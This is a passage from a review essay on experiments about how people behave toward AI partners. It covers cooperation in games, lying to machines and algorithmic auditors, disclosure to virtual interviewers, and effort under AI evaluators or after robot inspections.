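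Mutzner and colleagues think the label made no difference because the feedback hid who had done what, so people responded to the group's behaviour. That may be right, but the experiment did not test it, because every group got the same kind of feedback. Participants also contributed much the same amount whether the fourth player gave everything or nothing. The difference was not detectable, which suggests that they hardly noticed what that player did.

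The payoffs are another possible explanation. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so someone who held back a token deprived the supposed AI of 0.375 tokens and the two other people of a total of 0.75. Even a player who cared little about the AI could not be selfish toward it without also being selfish toward the other people. In Houser and Kurzban's robot groups, by contrast, a student's contribution benefited no other participant.

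Mutzner and colleagues also consider whether the human majority protected the AI. They cite Makovi and colleagues (2025), who did find a machine penalty in groups whose members believed that all their partners were machines. Letting group members punish each other raised cooperation with the machines, but the penalty disappeared only when members could both reward and punish. Results from teams with one AI member may therefore not apply to teams made up mostly of AI agents.

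### Partners that can talk

Experiments with language models as partners have begun to produce results that differ from the older averages. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, during a repeated game and told them it was an AI. The 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing.

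Participants who played against the AI without chatting cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round gave 85%. Participants who played against a person and chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI. That gap was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three games, so the safest reading is that people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a person.

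Two features of the design weaken the comparisons. No group played against a person without chat, so it is unclear whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the group with human partners played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos regard the two student populations as comparable, but a difference between the universities could account for part of either result.

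In this game, cooperating was also in a player's own interest. If she defects once and her partner never cooperates again, she gains 7 points in that round and loses 13 in each later one. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so she can expect to play four more and lose 52 points in them. GPT-5.2 did not always retaliate forever, but it punished defection for longer than people did. The second player in the American trust game faced no such consequences, which may explain much of the gap between the 34% who shared with an AI there and the 84% who cooperated with one here.

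Participants played differently against the AI. When they chatted before every round, tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, best described about 40% of those facing a person but almost none of those facing the AI. Against the AI, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever happened. The two strategies lead to the same moves until the partner defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so participants may have had little reason to be on their guard. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

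People can expect more of language models than of other people. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a paid experiment with a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. If everyone reasons the game through, they all choose zero. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero. The researchers took this as a sign that people expect such models to be rational and cooperative.

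Recent results are mixed. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as AI or human, and according to Mutzner and colleagues the cooperation rates did not differ significantly. But Anwar and Georgalos cite three 2025 papers in which people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an algorithm. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) also reports that trust, fairness and cooperation fall when people know that an AI is deciding on someone else's behalf.

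The chats with GPT-5.2 also provide some evidence on promise-keeping. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Because cooperating was usually profitable, it is hard to tell whether they would have kept their word to the AI in a game where breaking it was profitable and safe.

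## Lying and confiding to machines, 2013 to 2026

A player who takes all 100 points in a trust game breaks no rule, so someone who is stingy with computer players might still refuse to lie about a result to collect more money. Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty directly in Zurich from 2013, in two experiments with a total of 848 people. Their machines were a web form and a recorded voice, not AI, but later researchers who studied chatbots and automated auditors started from these results.

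### Ten coin tosses by call, chat, form or recording

The 468 participants in the first experiment were students at two Zurich universities. An experimenter contacted each of them over Skype and asked them to toss a coin ten times in private and write down the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), so a student could get 20 francs by lying.

Within each year, the researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four ways of reporting. Some read out their results to the experimenter in a Skype call without video, and some typed them to the experimenter in a Skype chat. Others entered them in an online form, and the rest called an automated line that prompted them with recordings of the experimenters' voices. All the students only had to answer "heads" or "tails" for each toss, and they knew beforehand how the reporting would work and that nobody would ask about their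 answers.

| How students reported | Year | Students | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 2013 | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Chat with a person | 2013 | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Web form | 2013 | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Call to a person | 2014 | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 2014 | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Web form | 2014 | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

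Over both years, students reported 7.6% of losing tosses as wins when calling a person and 23.4% when using the web form. The gap was nearly the same in 2013 and 2014, although all the 2014 participants were new.

Unlike a form, a call involves both speech and a listener, and the chat and the recorded line separate the two. Students who typed to a person cheated about as little as those who spoke to one, and significantly less than those who typed into the form. Students who spoke to the recording cheated significantly more than those who spoke to a live experimenter, and about as much as those who used the form. The presence of a person therefore reduced cheating, while the sound of a human voice alone apparently did not. But only 69 students used the recorded line, and the 95% interval for their cheating rate runs from about 11% to 29%, so a modest benefit from the voice is possible.

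Students also told bigger lies to the machines. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins in ten tosses. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. In the 2013 web-form group, 7% claimed ten wins out of ten, which should happen to one honest student in a thousand. Reports of six or seven wins were about equally common with people and machines, and in both cases more common than honest reporting would produce. Many students seem to have been willing to add a win or two in front of an experimenter, but few to claim a total that looked like a lie.

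Maréchal and colleagues take this as a sign that students cared about their social image, and they checked some other explanations. If students had wrongly believed that a live experimenter could catch them, the most cautious students should have reacted most to having a listener, but the researchers found no reliable link between students' attitudes to risk and what they reported. Students also felt no more rushed with a person than with a machine, rating time pressure at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 6 in both cases. The researchers cannot rule out that callers dreaded a cough or some other reaction on the line, though that would presumably also be a worry about what the listener thinks.

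The researchers also described the experiment to 156 people online, who imagined reporting to the experimenter and to the recorded voice. Participants expected to feel much less that someone was present with the recording, and to care much less about the impression they made. Both differences were about 1.5 standard deviations. This supports the explanation, but imagined reactions may well be stronger than real ones.

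Even in the machine conditions, an experimenter had welcomed every student and knew the student's name, and a person would handle the payment. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having nobody there when students reported. They might have cheated more if they had thought no person would ever look at their answers.

Two earlier studies compared reports by telephone and by computer and found no significant difference. Maréchal and colleagues consider them inconclusive because the telephone added both a voice and a listener, so neither study could isolate the listener's effect. That is a good reason not to treat these studies as evidence about human presence, but it doesn't explain why they found no difference. The Zurich comparison between a call and a web form had the same flaw and still showed a threefold gap. In one of the two earlier studies, published by Abeler, Becker and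 Falk in 2014, hardly anyone cheated, so there was little cheating for a change of channel to increase.

### The cost of lying

Economists have written several formal models of why people who can't be caught often tell the truth. Their shared idea can be put as a simple inequality. A person lies when

gain from the lie > inner cost of lying + cost of looking dishonest

Lying makes people uncomfortable even if nobody will ever suspect them. People also worry about looking dishonest, to a degree that depends on how suspicious their claim is and how much they care about the opinion of whoever receives it. Replacing the listener with a machine should reduce this worry but not the discomfort of lying.

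Suppose a student has tossed five wins and would earn 8 francs more by claiming nine. The discomfort of such a big lie is as bad for her as losing 3 francs, and looking like a liar is as bad as losing 7 francs in front of a person but only 1 franc in front of a web form. The total is 10 francs with a person, which is more than she would gain, but only 4 with the form, so she would claim nine only to the form. Claiming six would earn her 2 francs, cause perhaps 1 franc of discomfort and look innocent. She would therefore claim six to the experimenter and nine to the form, much as the Zurich reports suggest some students did.

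The inequality also implies that many people are as honest with a machine as with a person. A student who would feel terrible about lying reports five wins to anyone, and a student who doesn't care about lying or about the experimenter's opinion claims ten to anyone. Only people between these extremes change their behaviour. Even with the web form, the Zurich students honestly reported more than three-quarters of their losing tosses, giving up 2 francs each time, although nobody was listening or could catch them. Much of that honesty must come from their discomfort with lying.

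For the technician who bills an AI client, this suggests that a pleasant synthetic voice would do little to keep her honest, while a short call with a staff member when she reports her hours might do more. Maréchal and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of a bank by Laudenbach and colleagues (2018). Customers who got a call from their bank agent were less likely to default on a loan than customers who got only a letter. That study was not an experiment, and a call can also remind people of a debt or help them arrange payment.

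### Who chooses the machine

If it is harder to lie to a person, people who plan to lie should avoid dealing with one. Maréchal and colleagues tested this with 380 new participants, who first reported ten coin tosses on a web form. They claimed 58.4% wins, which is a cheating rate of about 17%. They then tossed the coin ten more times, wrote down the results and chose whether to report them by calling the experimenter or on the form again.

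About half chose each option. People who had claimed more wins the first time were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points for each extra win. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers took account of age, sex, nationality and field of study, though shyness could also affect such a choice.

Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could use customers' choice of channel to decide whom to audit. But the signal is weak for any one customer. Someone who claimed ten wins was only about 20 points more likely to choose the form than someone who claimed five, and a firm that treated the form as suspicious would investigate half its customers. Many people who chose to call were also dishonest. Because the researchers were mainly interested in the choice of channel, they invited only a random quarter of participants to make the second report, and 88 did. Callers claimed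 59.7% wins and form users claimed 65.9%. The cheating rate by phone was therefore about 19%, well above the 7.6% among callers in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that honest people may have been less likely to return, or that people may cheat more when they repeat a task.

Self-selection affects how to read every other experiment in this section. Researchers who assign people to a human or a machine measure how the other party changes behaviour. But when a firm opens an automated channel alongside its telephone line, people choose which to use, so dishonest reports may concentrate in the automated channel even if the machine changes nobody's conduct. The firm could then overestimate how much dishonesty automation causes.

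### Chatbots, tax software and shops

A chatbot is harder to classify than a web form because it answers in sentences and can seem to understand. Participants in Biener and Waeber's *Would I lie to you?* (2024) told either a person or a chatbot the result of a private random draw that determined their pay. As in Zurich, they were more honest with the person. The literature review in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) attributes this to social image, social norms, and how far participants saw the recipient as acting for itself.

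The same review describes a tax-reporting experiment by LaMothe and Bobek (2020), in which people were more willing to misreport to tax software than to a human tax professional. The explanation was again that people had a weaker sense that someone was there. Like the technician's AI client, the software loses nothing by the lie, though the tax authority loses revenue.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation for customers' misbehavior in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*. They argue that people expect to feel less guilty about cheating a machine. In the inequality, a machine would then lower people's inner reluctance to lie as well as their concern about looking dishonest. This fits the trust games, in which Americans felt less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person. If a lack of guilt is the problem, naming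 the business that pays for false claims could help even when no person is listening.

The role a firm gives its AI may also matter. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports, from one field study and four scenario experiments, that consumers behaved less ethically toward AI agents presented as servants than toward ones presented as partners. The proposed reason is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that ordinary moral rules do not apply in a particular case. If this holds more widely, advertising an AI agent as a tireless helper could make customers less honest.

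*No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) compares several of these explanations. UK participants read about everyday situations that tempted a customer to be dishonest with either an employee or an AI agent. In a pilot study, 94 people read that an airline had lost a man's luggage, worth £500, and would pay up to £1,500 without proof. They guessed that he would claim £726 if an employee processed the claim and £807 if an AI did. In another study, 128 people imagined that an online shop had mistakenly given them a 30% discount on a £1,000 computer instead of 10%. They were more inclined to keep the extra £200 without reporting the mistake when an AI was serving them (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than when an employee was (4.7).

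People who imagined dealing with the AI also worried less about making a bad impression, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater willingness to keep the money. They did not feel more entitled to the money than the others. A further study of 241 people did not support moral disengagement as the explanation, but it compared AI agents with employees rather than servants with partners.

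These are scenario studies, so they deserve less weight than the coin-toss experiments. In all three, the gap between AI and employee was modest, at around 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and only narrowly reached statistical significance. Keeping quiet about a shop's mistake is also easier to excuse than making a false statement, so the discount scenario may be weak evidence about lying. But the gap was in the same direction as in the experiments that paid people for their reports.

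Espartel and colleagues also tried to narrow the difference between AI and employee by telling some participants that the shop audited its discounts often and would notice the error. On average, the difference did not shrink. The feeling of not being judged appeared to matter most for people who cared little about being moral and thought the shop would never find out, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

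In Espartel and colleagues' last study, half of the 196 participants first wrote about a time when they had worried that someone was judging them. This did not make an AI agent seem any more capable of judging them. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in what people believe about the agent, and that reminders won't help. The claim about reminders is too strong, because the writing task concerned an unrelated episode in the participant's past. The study did not test telling customers that a named employee reads the conversations, which would change what they believe about who is judging them.

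### When the machine can check

Nobody could check a coin toss in Zurich, but the property firm might compare the technician's hours with its door log. If a lie can be detected, the liar must also count the expected penalty among the costs on the right-hand side of the inequality. If people think a machine misses fewer lies than a person does, it could then deter them better.

*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* describes an experiment with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student drew a card from an urn of 100 cards, numbered from 1 to 6, and privately reported its number. One winner in each session stood to receive €15 times the number they had reported. In some sessions the experimenter audited the winner's report by drawing numbered balls, and in others a computer algorithm ran the same procedure. Higher reported numbers were more likely to be checked. A winner caught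 lying could still get the full prize, but larger lies made this less likely. Otherwise, they received only €7.50 times the true number.

The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2. The researchers counted the remaining cards after each session, so they could tell who had lied, which is impossible with coins. A winner who had drawn a 2 got €30 for reporting it honestly. If he reported a 6, he had a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, an average of €60. If he reported a 4, he had an 80% chance of €60 and a 20% chance of €15, an average of €51. A cautious liar might still prefer the 4 because it was less likely to leave him with only €15.

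When the researchers explained these rules, about 48% of students lied to the human auditor and 49% to the algorithm, and the lies were of similar size. In other sessions the instructions said only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the prize. With the rules hidden, 40% lied to the person and 58% to the machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Eighteen of the 22 students who lied to the machine claimed a 6, compared with about half of those who lied to the person. On average the lies to the machine were 0.7 points larger.

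The researchers suggest that people who know the odds calculate, so it no longer matters to them who runs the audit. When the rules are hidden, people have less to calculate, and the difference in social image concern reappears. This is plausible, but both findings are uncertain. The two groups that knew the rules had only 48 and 41 students, so the true difference in the share of liars could be 20 points in either direction. The finding about larger lies compares 17 liars with 22 and is only just significant. The evidence on hiding the rules is stronger, because doing so made lies larger with both auditors, and by more with the machine.

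A firm that checks invoices automatically therefore has a reason to explain how the checks work. Doing so may not reduce the number of people who pad their hours, because about half of the students lied even when they knew the rules, but it may limit how much they add. Tax authorities have a reason to doubt that automated checks will frighten people into honesty, because the students lied most boldly to a machine whose methods they did not know. Between 83% and 91% of the students in each group thought that humans make more errors than machines, so they did not regard machines as lax.

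The same review cites experiments in which a machine watched people without checking anything. Petisca and colleagues (2022) used a robot, and Mol and colleagues (2020) used a digital avatar. People cheated less than when alone, provided that the machine seemed aware of what was going on, even though it could not intervene. Maréchal and colleagues mention another experiment, by Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in which a robot reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

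These results seem to conflict with the failure of the recorded voice in Zurich. One difference is that the recording only asked for the next answer and gave no sign of awareness, while a robot that appears to follow events may seem able to judge people, or at least to report on them. Some of the robot results may also not replicate. Researchers once thought that a picture of watching eyes made people more honest and generous, but several later studies failed to find the effect, and two meta-analyses in 2017 found that artificial signs of surveillance do not increase generosity.

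### When the truth is embarrassing

In all the experiments so far, the truth was dull and the lie paid. A doctor who asks how much a patient drinks is in the opposite position. The patient gains no money by giving a low number, but avoids an awkward moment. Adding this motive to the inequality gives:

gain from the lie + embarrassment it avoids > inner cost of lying + cost of looking dishonest

Two of these terms depend on someone else's opinion, and a machine reduces both. Reporting a coin toss truthfully isn't embarrassing, so a machine only makes lying easier. When people are asked how much they drink, no money is at stake and a low number arouses little suspicion, so a machine mainly removes the reason to lie.

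In marketing experiments, consumers were more likely to lie to an AI agent than to a person when the lie would bring them a material benefit, and less likely when it would only make them look good. They saw the AI as having little capacity for emotion, so they had less reason to impress it. Customers buying something embarrassing feel less awkward with a chatbot than with a human sales assistant.

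Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, studied candour in health-screening interviews conducted by an animated character on a screen. They led some participants to believe that a person was operating the character and others that it was fully automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Both groups saw the same character, so its appearance or manner can't explain the difference.

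These figures measure openness, not accuracy, because nobody checked whether the participants' answers were true. Researchers who ask about stigmatised subjects usually assume that the higher figure is closer to the truth. That is reasonable for drinking or symptoms of depression, which few people would invent to impress a health worker, but less so when the person could gain from a diagnosis.

In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied American soldiers back from a year in Afghanistan. Soldiers often hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress because the official questionnaire goes on their military record. Those in the study reported more symptoms to an automated virtual interviewer than on the official form or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger group of serving and former soldiers showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant.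 The researchers compared the virtual interviewer only with forms, so the study can't show that soldiers would tell it more than they would tell a person. The result does suggest that having no audience is not enough to make people open up, since the anonymous form had no audience either. Lucas and colleagues think the conversation helped by building rapport.

If so, human-like features may help encourage candour even though the recorded voice in Zurich did not make anyone more honest. An interviewer that seems friendly can draw people out, provided they still believe it will not judge them, so it is important that they know what they are talking to. In the experiments with shoppers, those who worried most about the impression they made tended to assume that an unidentified chat agent was human, presumably to be safe. When the agent was labelled as AI, shoppers responded better to it than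 to a human agent. A clear label may therefore help an AI interviewer that asks about symptoms, but it may also make people somewhat less honest when they bill an AI client.

Many real questions involve both money and embarrassment. Suppose an AI agent asks the technician whether she inspected the unit behind the hatch, and she did not. If she admitted this, she would lose pay and some pride. With a human manager, she would be more ashamed to admit the omission, but also more ashamed of being caught lying. Since a machine weakens both feelings, the inequality does not predict whether she would be more honest with it. The firm could make the answer easier to predict by promising to pay for the visit whatever she says. Her main reason to lie would then be embarrassment, which a machine can reduce.

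## Effort for AI evaluators and care in checking AI work, 2019 to 2026

Knowing that her client is an AI could affect the technician's diligence in opening the hatch, as well as her honesty about skipping the unit behind it. The coin-toss experiments don't measure diligence, because tossing a coin takes no effort. The near-zero average for task performance in Zhou and colleagues' review doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only set tasks.

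Researchers have mostly studied diligence when an AI system judges or manages a person's work, or when it has done part of a job and a person has to add to the result or check it.

### Feedback from an AI and feedback labelled as AI

When a company replaces a manager with software, it changes both the management its employees receive and what they believe about its source. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separated these two changes using data from a call centre, where employees of a large financial company in Asia phoned borrowers whose repayments were more than 15 days late. Every day the quality control department emailed employees a list of the mistakes in their calls, such as vague information or insulting remarks, and suggested better wording. Experienced managers had always prepared this feedback, but the company now had an AI system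 that could also prepare it.

The company randomly divided 265 new employees into four groups for a month. Half received feedback from the AI and half from managers. In each half, some employees were told the true source by email and the others were told the wrong one. The managers didn't know that some of their comments would go out under the AI's name, so they had no reason to write them differently. Everyone made 100 calls a day.

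| Real source of the feedback | Source named in the email | Employees | Average collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 69 | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received managers' feedback. Employees who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, and the loss was similar whichever source was real. The AI's feedback was much better, pointing out about 24 mistakes per email compared with 11 for the managers. Switching openly from managers to AI therefore raised collections by about 7%, while switching without telling employees raised them by about 13%.

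Everyone made the same number of calls, so the label must have affected how well people made them. When the email named the AI, employees had corrected fewer of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week (last column of the table). The reason seems to be that they took less notice of the same advice.

In a survey afterwards, employees who believed that an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried much more that AI would take their jobs. Tong and colleagues think both attitudes lowered performance, though they call the evidence only suggestive. An AI partner in the economic games doesn't threaten anyone's job, so this worry doesn't arise there. An employee who suspects that her employer is testing an AI to replace her has a reason to put less effort into her work, even if she thinks the AI is an excellent judge of it.

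The label lowered performance among employees who had been with the company for up to three months, but had no detectable effect on those who had been there longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that firms could give AI feedback to established staff and human feedback to newcomers. The comparison is weak support for this suggestion, because nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months and each of the four subgroups had only about 66 people.

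### Writing for an AI judge

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 Americans who agreed to write a message asking people to donate to a food bank. The researchers told some volunteers that a group of people would judge how effective the message was, and others that an AI algorithm would. Some volunteers in each condition could also earn a cent for every point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was among the best 20. The researchers timed the writing without telling the volunteers, then told everyone they could also write hashtags for the campaign if they wished.

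Across all volunteers, the type of judge made only a modest difference. Without performance pay, those who expected an AI judge wrote for 7 seconds less, out of an average of almost five minutes, and that difference could easily be chance. With performance pay, the gap was 23 seconds and borderline significant.

The effect was clearer among people who cared less about the cause. Before the task, the researchers asked volunteers how much priority the government should give to food shortages over other social problems, and they split the group at the median answer, as planned in advance. In the less committed half, volunteers with an AI judge wrote for 36 seconds less without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it, or 12% to 14% less. Without performance pay, they also spent 16% less time on the optional hashtags. In the more committed half, the type of judge had no detectable effect on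 writing time, and the difference between the halves was statistically significant.

Performance pay raised effort but did not narrow this gap. Among the less committed, it added about 29 seconds of writing with either kind of judge, so volunteers with an AI judge and performance pay wrote for about as long as volunteers with a human judge and no performance pay. A charity could use performance pay to recover the lost time, but it would be paying for something it used to get free. Apart from the $10 prize, the incentive was tiny. An extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a score only about two points higher, which was worth two cents. We can therefore learn little from this result about jobs in which pay depends heavily on an evaluation.

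It is less clear why people write less for an AI. Volunteers thought the AI was much worse than people at identifying effective messages (by about 0.6 standard deviations), and also less fair. Abel and colleagues conclude that the main reason is doubt about the AI's judgement, since there is little point in working an extra minute if the judge can't tell a good message from an adequate one. But when the researchers controlled for these doubts, the gap among less committed volunteers shrank only from 41 seconds to 31. Doubt was the most important of the three perceptions they measured, but it explained only about a quarter of the effect.

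The committed volunteers are another reason to think that doubt about an AI's judgement isn't enough to reduce effort. They rated its judgement about as poorly as everyone else did, but still wrote for as long as they would have for human evaluators. Perhaps they were writing for the donors who might read the message and didn't much mind who scored it. If so, an AI evaluator would make more difference to a technician who mainly wants a good report than to one who cares whether the tenants can breathe.

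Abel and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem a better judge by truthfully telling one group that it would consider how sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable each message was. These volunteers expected emotional language to score better, but they did not rate the AI as fairer or more capable, and they did not spend more time writing than volunteers with an ordinary AI judge. Frequent users of AI thought more highly of the AI's judgement but did not put in more effort for it either. That comparison is weaker evidence because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

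A week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and could then write a campaign slogan for no extra pay. Among those who had not been offered performance pay, people with a low score from the AI spent about 13 seconds (20%) less on the slogan than people with a low score from human raters, though this estimate is imprecise. After a high score, the source of the rating made no significant difference. Abel and colleagues also cite Granulo and colleagues (2024), who found that workers under algorithmic management offered less help to coworkers, another kind of effort that contracts rarely cover.

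Some of the reaction to automated evaluation may be unrelated to how well a machine judges. In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) studied the effect of making a manager fix the rules in advance, using an online experiment in which participants acted as managers and workers. In the ordinary process, the manager saw the worker's performance before deciding whether it deserved a bonus. In the automated process, the manager set the required level beforehand and a program applied it. The bonus cost the manager nothing, and workers chose a performance level instead of doing a real task.

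Workers chose significantly lower performance under the automated process, even though a person had set the standard in both cases. Whether the manager or chance had selected automation made no difference. Workers considered the two processes about equally fair and trustworthy, but they expected different thresholds for the bonus. Strobel thinks these expectations are the likelier cause of the lower performance. Perhaps a worker who faces a fixed threshold sees no point in exceeding it, while a manager who looks at the result might reward something extra. Employers could mistake this reasoning for a dislike of AI.

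### An AI manager that pays less

Experiments on AI management have had conflicting results, and one suggests that workers may tolerate treatment from an AI that they would resent from a person. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players as workers in the computer game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

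Some workers had a skilled human player as their manager, and others had a program that scored their progress towards the pickaxe by rules that people had defined. The human managers rated 46% of attempts as advanced, and the program only 1%. Average pay per attempt was 29 cents under the human managers and 18 cents under the program, about 40% less. Yet workers managed by the program did not consider their ratings less fair, and the motivation they reported before each new attempt was not significantly lower.

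Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own opinion of their skill under human managers, but much less under the program. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less intention, and so less disrespect, in an impersonal system. Similarly, people in the ultimatum game accepted low offers more readily from a computer. Strobel also cites five scenario studies by Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology than by other people, who seemed more controlling.

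Some of this tolerance has a more ordinary explanation. The program differed from human managers mainly in that it hardly ever rated workers above their own assessment. It was not clearly more likely to rate them below it. A worker who considers himself intermediate and gets an intermediate rating has little to complain about. Each worker also had only one manager, so nobody knew that people with human managers were earning more, though workers in a real company might find out.

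The experiment also included a harsher AI manager, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, which paid 60% less than the human managers. Its workers thought their ratings less fair and became less motivated. Dong and colleagues conclude that some AI managers can cut pay without a backlash and others cannot. The difference between the two AI managers is less clear than that suggests. The estimated drop in motivation was half as large under the milder one, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the two drops could have been equal. Reported motivation is also not the same as effort. Unlike in the call-centre experiment, workers never received the same ratings under different labels, so the effect of knowing that the manager is an AI can't be separated from the effect of the ratings themselves.

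The type of task may explain why the food-bank volunteers and the Minecraft players reacted so differently. Progress towards a pickaxe is easy to measure by rules, but the emotional force of an appeal is not. Strobel cites a scenario study by Lee (2018) in which people thought algorithms were as fair as human managers for mechanical tasks, but less fair for tasks that need subjective judgement.

Another possibility is that people care more about a person's opinion than a machine's, whether it is good or bad, so a poor rating from a machine hurts less and a good one pleases less. An experiment by Corgnet (2023), also cited by Strobel, fits this idea. Workers reacted less badly when an algorithm chose whom to dismiss than when a person did. Those who kept their jobs generally worked better after a person had chosen them, though this difference was not significant for most tasks. For volunteers,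 whose main reward is appreciation, losing a human judge could easily do more harm than good.

### When AI has already done part of the work

In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, 3,628 participants from nationally representative panels in the United States and the Netherlands rated slogans about drinking enough water under a human or an AI label. Nobody judged the participants, who could then offer a slogan of their own. About 26% did. The AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of the average, with a 95% interval from less than 1 point to about 6 points.

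The label reduced the share by about 4.5 points among Dutch participants, who accounted for most of the effect, and by less than 1 point among Americans. But the American estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be 6 points, and the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The data are therefore weak evidence that Americans and Dutch people react differently. A simpler explanation is that there is one modest effect, which the larger Dutch sample measured more accurately.

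Participants' opinions of the slogans do not explain the drop. They rated identical slogans lower under the AI label and had less confidence that an AI could write a good one. If people offered slogans when they thought the campaign needed better ones, they should have offered more under the AI label. Participants found the task only slightly less meaningful under that label, by about 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. They may have inferred that a campaign that uses AI to write its slogans isn't interested in amateurs' ideas, but the experiment did not test this.

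Abel and Johnson (2025) found an apparently opposite result in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They asked 654 Americans to read the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half of the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Participants then stated how much money they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying text, to read the ending. Those who offered enough minutes read the ending and later copied text for one minute. In this group, participants who had been told that ChatGPT wrote the story copied 19.4% more words, a statistically significant difference.

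Participants in the typing experiment had agreed to type for a minute in exchange for the story's ending, and could choose only how fast to type. Their typing was just as necessary when an AI had written the story. In the slogan experiment, participants believed that an AI had just done the task they were invited to do, and they had no obligation to contribute. An AI label may therefore discourage people from adding to work that an AI has already done without making them lazier in general.

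The typing result is also less reliable. Only people who had offered enough work took part, and those keen to finish a story by ChatGPT may differ from those keen to finish one by Brown. Abel and Johnson used the typing to check whether people with the AI label felt less satisfied with the story, not as their main measure of effort. The number of words copied in a minute also depends on typing skill. Everyone made offers, and these were almost identical under the two labels, both in money and in minutes of work.

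### Checking behind a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked whether people inspect items less carefully when a robot has already inspected them. They had 42 students look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

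Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards with red marks where a robot arm had supposedly found faults, and their job was to correct its errors. The researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment but left out five faults in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students who followed the robot found 3.3. The evidence is not strong, since the difference would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

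Both groups of students uncovered around 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it, which fell from 19 seconds at the start to 11 seconds by the end. Both also said that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a firm can't judge the quality of a check from the time it took. The technician could spend twenty minutes on an AI's floor plan and still not notice that it leaves out a plant room.

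Psychologists have long found that people tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which they call social loafing. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. As the second person learned that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less often and missed more faults. Cymek and colleagues' own 2023 experiment had no group that checked work after a human inspector, so it can't show whether people are more careless after a machine than after an equally reliable colleague.

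Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had participants fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. The number of bags they filled and the mistakes they made did not differ between working alone and working with either kind of partner, although those with a robot tended to report the least effort. Working near a robot can improve performance. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment by Riether and colleagues (2012) in which a robot's presence affected people's performance much as a person's did.

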